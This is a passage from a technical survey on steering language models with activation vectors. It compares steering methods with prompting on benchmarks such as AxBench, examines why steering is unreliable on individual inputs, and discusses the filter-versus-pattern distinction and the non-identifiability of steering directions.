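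With these features, the SAEs steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma about as well as LoRA had in AxBench on several forums, but less well than prompting. When Jørgensen and Hansen picked 100 features at random and kept their original descriptions, the scores were about as poor as Wu and colleagues had reported, so the improvement came from the new selection and labels.

The setup differs from AxBench in several ways:

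- In AxBench, the concept comes first and the method has to find a direction for it. Jørgensen and Hansen started with all the features and tested only the ones that matched a tag well.
- Their concepts were popular topics with one-word or two-word names. Prompting also scored higher on these than on the AxBench concepts, which suggests that they were easier.
- They didn't run LoRA on the new concepts. They compared their SAE scores with the LoRA scores from AxBench, so the two methods faced different tasks.
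- They used different layers and SAEs with fewer active features, and they set a feature's strength to a fixed value instead of adding a multiple of its direction.
- They chose the steering strength using more instructions. They write that AxBench used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing one for each concept.

The result shows that some SAE features steer well and that researchers can find them using labelled data, but not that an SAE will have a good feature for a concept the user already has in mind, which AxBench tests. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering with features as a controlled way of damaging the model, and think it is more useful for research than in products.

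They also found answers that the judging model had rated 0 for the concept even though they clearly contained it. In a small trial, Danish students tended to give somewhat higher ratings than the model. Such errors would lower the scores of all methods, though not necessarily by the same amount.

### Broad traits and exact words

AxBench's low score for the difference of means is surprising after the earlier successes with sycophancy and similar traits. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, offer a likely explanation. They tested the same kind of concept at three levels of detail. At the first level, the model should express a broad trait, such as autonomy. At the second, it should do so in a particular manner, for example by emphasising that people make their own choices. At the third, it has to use a specific expression, such as "self-authored".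 The benchmark has 24 concepts at each level, and the score is again a harmonic mean of ratings for concept, instruction and fluency, but on a scale from 0 to 4. These are the averages for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma:

| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact words |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompting | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| RePS | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |
| Difference of means | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |

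Steering with the difference between two average activations worked as well as prompting for broad traits, but it had almost no effect when the target was exact words. Models from two other developers, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same sharp drop at the third level, exact words.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the feature descriptions behind AxBench tend to be about individual words and often miss more abstract concepts, so AxBench may have tested the difference of means mostly where it is weakest. The training examples may also have affected its results. Xu and colleagues used pairs of answers to the same question that differed as little as possible, so most unrelated differences cancelled out. In AxBench, the positive and negative examples were answers to different instructions.

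### Newer methods against prompting

*Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RePS, the trained method in the table. Each training example has two answers to the same instruction, the first with the concept and the second without. Training adjusts the vector so that adding it makes the first answer more likely than the second, and removing its direction from the activations makes the second more likely than the first. In tests on Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, RePS narrowed but did not close the gap with prompting. When used to suppress a concept, RePS also resisted attacks, hidden in the user's text, that defeated suppression by prompting.

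Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, started from the observation that a prompt is itself a way of changing activations. They took answers that a model had written with a steering prompt, ran them through the model with and without that prompt, and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The prompt had changed some tokens' activations strongly and others hardly at all, whereas most steering methods push every token equally. They therefore let the strength depend on the activation a:

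a′ = a + α × max(0, w·a + b) × z

Here z is the steering vector, α is the overall strength, and w and b are learned numbers that set the steering strength for each token. The researchers trained a separate set for every layer to reproduce the activations that the prompt caused.

On AxBench concepts from layer 20, this method scored 0.871 on the smaller Gemma, compared with 0.731 for prompting, and 1.120 on the larger one, compared with 1.075. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question. For personality traits, Heyman and Vandeputte compared methods at the steering strength where the text was as coherent as prompted text. On a small Llama model, trait expression scored 91.5 out of 100 with prompting, 92.5 with the new method and 28.9 with the ordinary difference of means. A version of the new method that pushed every token equally, but was otherwise trained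 the same way, scored 95.8. At least for these traits, most of the gain seems to come from training vectors in all layers to imitate a prompt, and little from varying the strength by token.

Formatting instructions were harder. The larger Gemma followed 85.7 percent of them with prompting and 71.9 percent with the best steering method. Some of these instructions specify a number, such as how many sections to write, which a single vector can't express. With a prompt and a vector together, the model followed 93.1 percent of the instructions with almost no loss of coherence.

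*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (October 2026), a broader comparison, is less favourable to steering. It covers 23 methods on two models and measures side effects on language quality, other tasks and safety. Some steering methods beat prompting on existing benchmarks, but none changed the target behaviour more than prompting without also causing more side effects. This ranking depends partly on how the evaluation combines the different side effects into one number. Trained vectors again did better than ones computed by simple subtraction.

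Evidence on larger models is scarcer and mixed. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reports that the number of steerable concepts in the Pythia family rose from 5 of 23 at 160 million parameters to 9 of 23 at 6.9 billion, with no further gain after 2.8 billion. In *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026), the OLMo model with 7 billion parameters did significantly better than the one with 32 billion in 8 of 16 combinations of dataset and method, and significantly worse in only 2. The scores in the second comparison depend on how varied and coherent the text is as well as on whether steering succeeds, which may be why a larger model could do worse. Neither Heyman and Vandeputte nor Xu and colleagues tested models above 9 billion parameters, so their results may not carry over to the much larger models that most people use.

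### Inputs that move the wrong way

All of these scores are averages, which can hide inputs on which steering has the opposite of the intended effect. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), Tan, Chanin and colleagues used the multiple-choice method of Panickssery and colleagues to examine this. The study covered 40 datasets, each about one behaviour, and two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Qwen 1.5 (14 billion).

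For each question, they measured the matching answer's logit minus the other answer's logit at seven steering strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. They then fitted a straight line to these logit differences, and its slope is the steerability. For example, if the difference is −1, 0.5 and 2 at strengths of −1, 0 and 1, the slope is 1.5. If the differences for another question are 1, 0.5 and 0, the slope is −0.5. The average slope is 0.5, even though the vector shifts the second question's logits away from the matching answer.

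In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the inputs. Some behaviours hardly responded to steering. Part of the variation depended on whether the answer that matched the behaviour was labelled A or B, or "Yes" or "No". Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the training examples, but the models were still easier to steer towards one label than the other, and the easier label differed between datasets.

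They also tested the vectors under changed prompts, such as an instruction to suppress the behaviour. Behaviours that were easier to steer under the original prompt were mostly also easier to steer under the new ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. But the effects were weaker on average under the new prompts, particularly for Qwen. Vectors carried over somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a drawback because people often want to steer a model towards something it wouldn't normally do.

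Largely the same behaviours were easy to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77 under the original prompts. Since the models differ in size, design and training data, Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset.

### Predicting which behaviours can be steered

In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) looked for properties of the training activations that predict where steering will fail. He used 36 of the same datasets with Llama 2, computed each vector from 250 pairs of answers, and tested it on 500 other questions.

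Steering moved about a third of all inputs the wrong way, and the share in individual datasets ranged from 3 to 50 percent. In the six most steerable datasets, steering raised the matching answer's logit lead by 2.12 to 3.15 on average. Because logits are on a logarithmic scale, this multiplies the matching answer's odds over the other answer by about 8 to 23. Even in these datasets, 9.5 to 22.5 percent of inputs moved the wrong way.

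The first predictor is how well the pairs agree. Braun measures the cosine similarity between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector, which is the average of these differences. If two pairs have differences of (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), and each difference has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, because the larger component of each difference cancels out.

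Because the differences partly cancel when averaged, the steering vector is shorter than a typical difference. In the most steerable datasets, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and in the least steerable ones it was more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the steering vector would be about 0.5 in the most steerable datasets and less than 0.25 in the least steerable. So even in the best datasets, the difference from a single pair is only loosely aligned with the steering vector.

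The second predictor is how well the vector separates the two kinds of answer. Braun projects the activations onto the line through the two averages and calculates

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √((variance₊ + variance₋)/2)

If the averages are 1 and −1 and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.5, d′ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 2, d′ is 1. For normally distributed groups, these d′ values correspond to AUROCs of about 0.998 and 0.76.

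Both measures correlated significantly with the average effect of steering and with the share of inputs that moved the wrong way. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) reports the same experiments more briefly and notes that they cover only one model, one steering method and multiple-choice questions. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* gives some support from other models, where a linear measure taken before steering had a correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the size of the effect. On two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, the correlation remained above 0.8 after excluding concepts for which the measure was near zero.

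Braun's second result, that well-separated behaviours are easier to steer, is compatible with AxBench, where the probe detected well and steered badly. AxBench compares different methods on the same concepts, while Braun compares different behaviours using the same method. Even when a behaviour is easy to steer, the direction that separates it best can be a poor one to steer with.

Linear classifiers that Braun fitted to the activations also completely separated the two kinds of answer, even for some of the least steerable behaviours. Overfitting alone could produce this separation, because he measured it on the same 1,000 activations he had used to fit the classifiers, and each activation has 4,096 numbers. The difference of means cannot fit individual examples in this way, which may be why the overlap along it was more informative about steering.

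### Known answers in vision and in language

Researchers in both fields have looked for tests with a known right answer, but the answers they had were of different kinds:

| Test | What the researchers knew independently | What they compared it with |
|---|---|---|
| Captions on pictures (Kim and colleagues) | Each network's accuracy without captions | TCAV scores for image and caption |
| Objects pasted into scenes (Yang and Kim) | Which network needed the objects | Each method's rating of the objects |
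| Changed contrast in tissue images (Pfau and colleagues) | How far each prediction moved | The order of the sensitivities |
| Tags on X-rays (Adebayo and colleagues) | Which networks relied on the tag | Whether TCAV revealed the tag |
| AxBench detection | Which texts GPT-4o-mini wrote to contain the concept | The direction's score for each text |
| Multiple choice (Tan and colleagues, Braun) | Which answer matches the behaviour | The change in that answer's lead |
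| AxBench steering | Nothing beyond the description of the concept | A language model's ratings |

The vision tests examined whether a concept direction correctly shows what a network relies on. Researchers gave the network something to rely on, or measured its reliance by changing the pictures, and then checked whether the direction gave the same result. The language tests measured how well a direction finds the right texts or produces the desired output. A high score on them doesn't show that the model normally relies on the direction. A direction could also pass most of the vision tests and still be useless for changing what a network does.

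The choice of control also affects whether a direction appears to work. TCAV's significance test compares a concept with random pictures. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) includes a stricter control for vectors meant to make a model perform a particular word task. It compares each vector with a random direction and with vectors computed for other purposes, all of the same length. In a Llama model, the intended vector had an effect of 0.82 on the paper's scale, and none of the four comparison directions exceeded 0.09. In a Qwen model, three of the vectors computed for other purposes had effects of 0.61 to 0.67, larger than the intended vector's 0.54. A random control alone would have missed this, because the random direction had an effect of only 0.18.

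TCAV scores, AUROCs and AxBench steering scores can't be compared directly. A TCAV score of 0.9 means the concept has a positive effect of unknown size on most of a class's pictures, while 0.5 means no consistent effect. An AUROC of 0.9 means good detection, and 0.5 is chance. AxBench steering scores run from 0 to 2. Prompting scored about 0.9, and an answer that fails on any rating gets 0.

The TCAV score's closest counterpart in steering is the share of inputs that move the right way, since both measure how often a step along a direction raises a chosen output. If a third of inputs move the wrong way, as in Braun's experiments, the equivalent TCAV score is about 0.67. Steering takes a much larger step, though, and it has an intended effect, so a vector for honesty that makes a third of the answers less honest has failed on those answers. TCAV doesn't specify which way the logit should move,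 so a score of 0.67 may correctly describe a network in which stripes lower the zebra logit for a third of zebra pictures.

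## If a direction works, is it the model's own concept?

Linear probes in AxBench detected concepts as well as differences of means did, but steered less than half as well. A likely reason is that the two methods usually find different directions. A probe finds the direction that best separates activations with the concept from activations without it, whereas a difference of means shows how those two groups of activations differ on average. Several years before TCAV, neuroscientists who fitted linear classifiers to brain recordings had explained why the two directions differ.

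### Filters and patterns

*On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) gives an example with two channels of a brain recording. The first contains a brain signal and a much stronger heartbeat, and the second contains only the heartbeat. Subtracting the second from the first leaves the brain signal, so the best classifier has the weights (1, −1). The second channel has a large weight only because it helps to cancel the heartbeat, but someone who read the weights as a map of the brain signal would conclude that the signal is equally strong in both channels. Haufe and colleagues warn that a surgeon who relied on such weights could cut in the wrong place.

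The classifier's weights are called a filter, and they predict the label from the data. A pattern lists how strongly the signal appears in each channel, here (1, 0), and is used to predict the data from the label.

The same thing happens with activations. Suppose activations without a concept average (0, 0) and activations with it average (1, 0). Within each group, both numbers have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The second number has the same average in both groups, so by itself it says nothing about the concept. But when it is high, the first number is probably high for reasons unrelated to the concept, and a classifier can correct for that. If both groups are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best classifier has the weights

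w = Σ⁻¹(mean₊ − mean₋)

which point along (1, −0.8), 39 degrees away from the difference of means:

| Direction | Gap between the averages | Standard deviation within a group | Gap in standard deviations | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern, (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| Filter, (1, −0.8) | 1 | 0.6 | 1.67 | 0.88 |

The filter is clearly the better detector. But a step along it also lowers the second number, which doesn't change with the concept.

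Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix gives the corresponding pattern. Here Σw is proportional to (1 − 0.64, 0.8 − 0.8) = (0.36, 0), which points along the difference of means. The filter and the pattern are guaranteed to point the same way only when the numbers in the activation are uncorrelated and vary equally, which is unlikely in a trained network.

Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 recordings with 64 channels, in which they knew the true pattern. The filters from three versions of logistic regression had average correlations of only 0.44 to 0.76 with the true pattern, while the patterns computed from those filters had correlations of 0.96 to 0.99. Across the simulations, the filters consistently put large weights on a corner of the grid that contained no signal. TCAV's significance test checks whether results are consistent when the random pictures change, so a filter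 that is wrong in the same way every time would pass.

A pattern can also carry more than its concept, as White's smile vector did before he balanced the examples.

### Tests with inserted artefacts

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) apply this distinction to CAVs. An ordinary CAV is a filter, because it consists of a classifier's weights. They propose using the pattern instead, which is the covariance between the activations and the concept label, divided by the label's variance. For two labels, this is the difference between the mean activations of the two groups. If the label is 1 for a share p of the examples and 0 for the rest, the covariance is p(1 − p)(mean₊ − mean₋) and the variance is p(1 − p), so dividing leaves mean₊ − mean₋.

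To find out which kind of vector is more accurate, Pahde and colleagues tested them on concepts whose true direction they could measure. They added timestamps to some photographs of melanomas and brightened some X-rays of children's hands. They also generated pictures of birds in which a single part, such as the wings, determined the class. To measure each concept's direction, they took pairs of pictures that differed only in that concept and subtracted one picture's activation from the other's.

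In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an image classifier, the patterns had a higher cosine similarity with these true directions than the filters did. The filters separated the pictures better, as in the worked example. The patterns aligned better partly by construction, since a difference of means estimates the average of these differences if the two groups are otherwise alike. Still, the change in activation when someone adds a timestamp is a reasonable definition of the network's timestamp direction, and the usual CAV wasn't the best estimate of it.

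The error can reverse the sign of a sensitivity and so change a TCAV score. In the worked example, if the gradient of a class's logit is (1, 2), the sensitivity is 1 along the pattern but 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 along the filter.

The bird pictures provided a test on real networks. Only one part identifies each class, so an accurate network must use it, and that part's TCAV score should be far from 0.5. The scores for VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0 were as far from 0.5 as possible with patterns, but not with filters. In ResNet-18, every kind of CAV reached that maximum. Distance from 0.5 treats scores of 0 and 1 as equally good, although 0 would mean that wings count against the class they define. Pahde and colleagues show an example of that error, in which noise in VGG16's filter made the overall sensitivity to wings negative.

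### Correcting a shortcut

The doctor in Kim and colleagues' study wanted to tell the network to give one sign of disease less importance. Pahde and colleagues used an existing method that does roughly this. It continues training the network with an added penalty,

(gradient of the class logit · CAV)²

which is the square of TCAV's sensitivity. The network is penalised for any change in its output when the activation moves along the CAV. If the CAV points the wrong way, training discourages the wrong thing and the network can keep using the shortcut.

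After the correction, they tested the networks on pictures that all contained the artefact. The table shows the percentage classified correctly. The middle column gives the best result from four ways of fitting a linear classifier:

| Network and artefact | Uncorrected | Best filter | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, timestamp | 54 | 60 | 73 |
| ResNet-18, brightness | 48 | 74 | 67 |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 55 | 55 | 61 |
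| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 46 | 50 | 61 |

Patterns did better in three of the four cases. The largest gain on timestamps came with a drop in ResNet-18's accuracy on pictures without timestamps, from 84 to 76 percent, compared with 83 percent for the best filter. Neither kind of CAV improved the accuracy of these two networks on sticking plasters, an artefact that really occurs in the skin photographs. Pahde and colleagues point out that the plasters had little effect on the networks to begin with.

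They suggest that a filter may be a better choice than a pattern if a user only wants to know whether a concept is present in a picture.

### Truth directions and a reason to prefer averages

The best-known direction of this kind in language models is for truth. According to *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on how language models work, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that a linear probe could distinguish true statements from false ones across many topics and datasets. This makes it less likely that the probe relied on a feature of one topic. But we can't tell from accuracy alone which direction to use for steering, since the direction that best separates the two classes may be 39 degrees or more from the difference between their means.

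A simple argument supports steering with the difference of means. Suppose a later part of the model computes r·a, the dot product of some weights r with the activation a, and this output is higher on average for true statements than for false ones. Then r·(mean₊ − mean₋) must be positive, so adding the difference of means raises the output. This holds for every such r, so the researcher doesn't need to know which weights the model uses. Adding a probe's direction doesn't guarantee an increase. With r = (1, 2) in the worked example, the output is higher by 1 on average when the concept is present, but adding the filter lowers it by 0.6.

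The argument assumes that the later part of the model is linear, which is at best roughly true for small steps. The argument also applies to every other property that differs between the two sets of examples.

### Measuring and intervening

Park and colleagues studied a similar distinction in the last layer of a language model. There, the probability of each possible next word y is proportional to

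exp(λ·γ(y))

where λ is the activation for the text so far and γ(y) is a fixed vector for the word. A concept such as male to female can therefore have two directions, one among the words and one among the activations.

A concept such as gender can have two directions, one for measuring it and one for intervening on it. The measuring direction comes from γ, the vector the model uses to score a word as the next word. The difference γ("queen") − γ("king") should point the same way as γ("woman") − γ("man"), and its dot product with the activation gives the log odds of "queen" over "king". The intervening direction is the difference between the activations for texts such as "She is the monarch of England" and "He is the monarch of England". Adding it to an activation should change only gender.

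The direction that measures a concept can differ from the direction that changes only that concept. Suppose the measuring direction is (1, 0) for "female" and (0.8, 0.6) for "French". Adding (1, 0) to the activation raises the log odds of female words by 1, but it also raises the log odds of French words by 0.8. Adding (0.6, −0.8) raises the log odds of female words by 0.6 and leaves those of French words unchanged, because 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. So to change one concept without changing others, we need to know the measuring directions for the others too.

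Park and colleagues connect the two directions by replacing the ordinary dot product of word vectors, u·v, with

uᵀMv

where M is the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. This causal inner product is their measure that puts independent concepts at right angles. Multiplying a measuring direction by M gives the intervening direction. This lets researchers compute a steering vector from pairs of words, which are much easier to find than pairs of texts that differ in only one concept.

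Park and colleagues choose M by assuming that, for a word picked at random from the vocabulary, knowing whether it is French tells us little about whether it is female. This assumption leaves one free number per dimension, and they set all of these numbers to 1 because they have no principle for choosing them. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles Park and colleagues report appear practically everywhere, including between concepts that shouldn't have them. If so, finding a right angle is weak evidence that the inner product reflects meaning.

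Probes and steering vectors can also differ before the last layer. Doubling the first number in every activation and halving the weights that read it leaves the network's computation unchanged, but it turns a difference of means of (3, 4) into (6, 4) and a probe with weights (3, 4) into (1.5, 4), so two vectors that were identical now point in different directions. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, prove that no rule can convert probes into steering vectors consistently under all such changes without a separately supplied inner product. They find the same kind of ambiguity in a well-known study of how language models refuse requests. The researchers in that study added a vector to activations, which depends on the vector's length, and also removed the activations' component along it, which depends only on the vector's direction. Both operations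 worked, and the study counted both as evidence for a single refusal direction. Yao and colleagues accept both operations as valid but say that they support different claims.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, propose a way to steer with a probe in the last layer. Their method, dual steering, has three steps:

1. Convert the activation into the average word vector, with each word weighted by its predicted probability.
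2. Add a multiple of the probe's weights to that average.
3. Find the activation that would produce the new average.

Dual steering provably picks the activation that changes the model's predictions the least among all activations with a given probe score. The change is measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. One test used a probe to change verbs from forms such as "maintain" to "maintains" in a Gemma model with 4 billion parameters. Adding the probe's weights to the activation made the unrelated word "to" much more likely partway through the change, while dual steering moved probability straight from "maintain" to "maintains". The method still needs a good probe, and the proof covers only activations that determine the output probabilities directly, whereas most steering takes place in earlier layers.

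### Different vectors, similar effects

Suppose a vector makes a model more polite and has few side effects. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that this doesn't make it the model's politeness direction, because infinitely many other vectors would work equally well.

Let J be the matrix of rates at which each output logit changes as each number in the activation changes. For a small strength s, steering along v changes the logits by about s·Jv. If v₀ is a direction that doesn't affect the logits, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

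J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

and v + v₀ steers exactly as v does. For example, if the logits ignore the third number in an activation, (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 5) have the same effect, although their cosine similarity is only 0.2.

The argument depends on such a v₀, which may not exist. The vocabulary has more words than the activation has numbers, so every direction could affect some logit. J also changes from one prompt to the next, and v₀ must have no effect for any prompt. Venkatesh and Kurapath estimate that most directions are inactive, because across 200 prompts the activations varied noticeably along only about 60 of the 4,096 dimensions in a Llama model. But 200 points can't vary along more than 199 dimensions, so most dimensions would have looked inactive in any model. Pushing activations along a direction may also have a large effect even if they seldom vary along it. They acknowledge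 that they don't show that the directions with little variation are the same as the directions with no effect.

Many different steering vectors could produce the same test scores, even if every direction has some effect. A steering vector in this model has 4,096 numbers, and a typical test reduces its effect to a few average scores.

### Two models and five traits

Venkatesh and Kurapath tested the claim on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. They computed difference-of-means vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness, using 50 pairs of prompts for each. Other language models then scored the steered text for each trait. They compared two vectors using Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, and treated anything below 0.2 as negligible.

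First they added a random vector at right angles to the steering vector. Over ten random vectors per trait, d averaged 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. The random vectors had a length of 1, so this may have been a small change. If the steering vector had a length of 10, for example, its cosine similarity with the new vector would be 0.995. The new vector also contains the whole of the original, so we would expect a similar effect if the original were the concept's direction.

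A second comparison paired each trait's difference-of-means vector with one computed independently using PCA. The cosine similarity between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, and the largest d between their effects was 0.25. This seems to be better evidence that quite different vectors can have the same effect, but the tables for these tests don't compare steered text with unsteered text. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions and had similar effects, with a d of 0.19. Both may have made the text equally positive, or both may have had little effect.

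The logits give a more direct test. Here the added vector was as long as the steering vector. If it had no effect, the logits should hardly have moved. The table shows how far they moved, as the distance between the lists of logits before and after each change:

| Model and trait | Adding the steering vector | Then adding the vector at right angles |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 |
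| Qwen, truthfulness | 113.1 | 118.2 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 |
| Llama, truthfulness | 206.0 | 121.3 |

In Qwen, the supposedly inactive vector changed the output about as much as steering did. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise a different comparison, in which they replaced the steering vector with a random one of the same length. Adding the vector at right angles moved the logits only 0.67 to 0.73 times as far as this replacement in Qwen, and 0.47 to 0.68 times as far in Llama. But replacing one vector with another of the same length moves the activation about 1.41 times as far as adding one, because two random directions in so many dimensions are nearly at right angles. If the logits responded equally to every direction, the ratio would be about 0.71, roughly the ratio in Qwen.

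At most, the experiments show that some changes to a steering vector alter the output without much altering the trait the researchers measured. They don't show that the added vectors were inactive. A good steering score is therefore weak evidence that a direction is unique, and two vectors with the same score may have different side effects.

### Regions and subspaces

If no single direction stands for a concept, researchers can represent it as a region of activation space instead. *α-TCAV* mentions these concept activation regions, which Crabbé and van der Schaar introduced in 2022. They help when the concept's examples form separate groups. Suppose an activation is a single number, and examples of stripes are at −2 and 2 while the others are at 0. The difference of means is zero and no single threshold separates the two sets, but a region with two parts does. However, a region doesn't determine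 which way to push an activation, because an activation at 0 could reach the stripes by moving either way.

Another option is a subspace, which is a line, plane or higher-dimensional equivalent through the origin. Some language models, for example, represent the weekdays in a circle, which requires a plane.

No fixed vector can move every day forward on this circle, because the step to the next day points in a different direction for each day. If the seven days are evenly spaced, the step from Monday to Tuesday points almost the opposite way from the step from Thursday to Friday, with a cosine similarity of −0.90. Adding the first step to Thursday would therefore move it back towards Wednesday. A model could move every day forward by rotating the activation within the plane of the circle.

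Even when a concept has a usable direction, steering can affect prompts differently. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) measured, for each test prompt, the direction in which the concept changed the activation and the strength at which steering first made the concept appear in the text. Prompts with similar directions didn't need similar strengths (correlation −0.03). Braun had found that agreement between such directions helps predict which behaviours a vector can steer. This agreement may therefore help researchers choose a behaviour, but not how strongly to steer a given prompt.

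### When control needs the right direction

A developer who wants more polite answers can use any vector that makes the answers politer without making them worse in other ways. It doesn't matter whether that vector is the model's own politeness direction, or whether the model has one. Venkatesh and Kurapath agree that steering vectors can change behaviour reliably, and say their objection concerns only what the vectors represent.

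The reply is sound for adding a concept, as long as the developer tests for side effects on the kinds of prompts users will write. It is weaker for removing one. In the worked example, the groups' averages differ by (1, 0). Removing everything along that direction makes the averages equal, and no linear classifier can then separate the groups better than chance. The filter, (1, −0.8), was the better detector, but removing everything along it leaves part of the concept behind. The averages still differ, and a new classifier can separate the groups with an AUROC of 0.63. This is one reason Elazar and colleagues had to erase each property from BERT's activations repeatedly.

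## Which objections from the vision work reappear in language models?

Critics of TCAV made four main complaints. A CAV depends on the example pictures. It can encode more than the concept it is named after. It changes with the layer, and with where the concept appears in the pictures. And TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. Researchers compute steering vectors in much the same way, so we would expect similar problems. Researchers have found most of these problems in language models, often without referring to the vision work, as well as a few that the vision critics didn't raise.

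### New examples, new vectors

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that two CAVs for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08 when their examples came from different photograph collections. They didn't measure the similarity when both sets of examples came from the same collection. *Beyond Single Concept Vector* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) in effect made that comparison with text. For each of 16 concepts, such as "bird", GPT-4o wrote 5,000 descriptions that fit the concept and 5,000 that didn't. The researchers drew 1,000 of each at random, fitted a linear probe, and repeated this 1,000 times. In the second-to-last layer of three models, the cosine similarities between the vectors were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9. Two draws share fewer than a fifth of their examples, so overlap alone can't explain the similarity.

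Zhao and colleagues think even this much variation is a reason not to rely on a single vector. They treat the 1,000 vectors as draws from a normal distribution, with a separate mean and variance for each number in the vector, and call this distribution a Gaussian concept subspace. New vectors drawn from near its centre detected the concept about as well as the fitted ones, and sometimes better.

The benefit for steering is less clear. Zhao and colleagues asked a Llama 2 model for angry film reviews and tried to steer them towards joy at nine strengths. Average joyfulness peaked at 2.98 with a vector from the centre of the distribution and at 3.02 with a single probe trained on all the examples. The first vector produced more coherent text when each was used at its own peak, but the single probe did when both were used at the strength where the single probe peaked. The difference of means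 peaked at only 1.80, so the probe steered better than it did on this one task, the reverse of the AxBench result.

Changing the kind of prompt is a stricter test than drawing new examples from the same source. For each of 36 behaviours, Braun computed vectors from seven kinds of prompt. Some ended with the answer letter, as in Panickssery's method. Others added an instruction, five worked examples, or both. The cosine similarity between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, depending on which two kinds of prompt he compared. Braun and Zhao used different concepts, layers and ways of fitting the vector, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable. But they support Ramaswamy and colleagues' suspicion that the source of the examples matters more than which examples are drawn from it.

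Braun's seven vectors nevertheless steered about equally well on average, and a behaviour that was easy to steer with one was usually easy to steer with the others. Their effects on individual questions differed much more. For some pairs of vectors, the questions on which one worked best tended to be those on which the other worked worst. An average score can therefore hide the effect of the choice of prompts, much as it can hide the fact that many different vectors have similar effects.

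A steering vector's stability was a poor guide to how well it steered. When the prompts contained an instruction but no answer letter, the vector from only ten pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the final one for most behaviours. This is probably because every pair contained the same instructions, so the differences between the prompts were largely the same. These vectors steered no better than the rest. TCAV's significance test has a similar limitation, since it checks whether scores are consistent across repeated runs, and a consistent score doesn't show that the vector represents the intended concept.

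With few examples, the ordinary difference of means can have almost no effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* gave each method 24 labelled examples per concept and repeated the test with five different selections. On the smaller Gemma model, the difference of means improved the AxBench-style score by 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 2, while the improvement for a given concept typically varied by 0.039 between selections. The paper also shuffled the labels before computing the difference, which is the closest thing in this literature to TCAV's random CAVs. The shuffled version varied by 0.034, so most of the variation was probably noise. Heyman and Vandeputte's trained method improved the score by 0.63 and varied by 0.12.

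### What a pair of prompts can hold constant

Researchers who work with text write both halves of a contrast, so they can keep almost everything but the concept the same, as in Panickssery's pairs. Many prompts still differ in other ways. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) reports that the two sets of prompts often differ in length, syntax, shared words, answer format and the framing of the task. One of Venkatesh and Kurapath's formality pairs contrasts a request for a professional email summarising quarterly performance with a request for a text to a friend about how the quarter went. These requests also differ in the medium and the reader. Averaging over 50 pairs doesn't remove a difference that most of the pairs share.

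Even carefully matched examples leave the researcher to decide what the concept is. ICLR Blogposts' *Steering LLMs' Behavior with Concept Activation Vectors* compares two CAVs for "French" in a Llama 3 model. For one, the researchers added a request for French to English instructions, and for the other, they translated the instructions into French. Both classifiers were accurate on new examples, but the CAV from the translations left much less English in the model's answers. The demonstration used only three tasks, judged by eye. Both contrasts are clean, but the first separates requests for French from other requests, while the second separates French text from English text. Pfau and colleagues described the same problem for examples of "red".

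The same post describes accurate CAVs that couldn't produce the behaviour they represented. One was for repeating every word twice and another for including a particular emoticon. When the user explicitly asked for either behaviour, however, steering in the opposite direction could stop the model from complying.

The vision critics' objection to the choice of examples also applies to language models. Researchers can reduce the problem more easily with text if they write closely matched pairs of examples and try more than one kind of pair.

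### Side effects of steering

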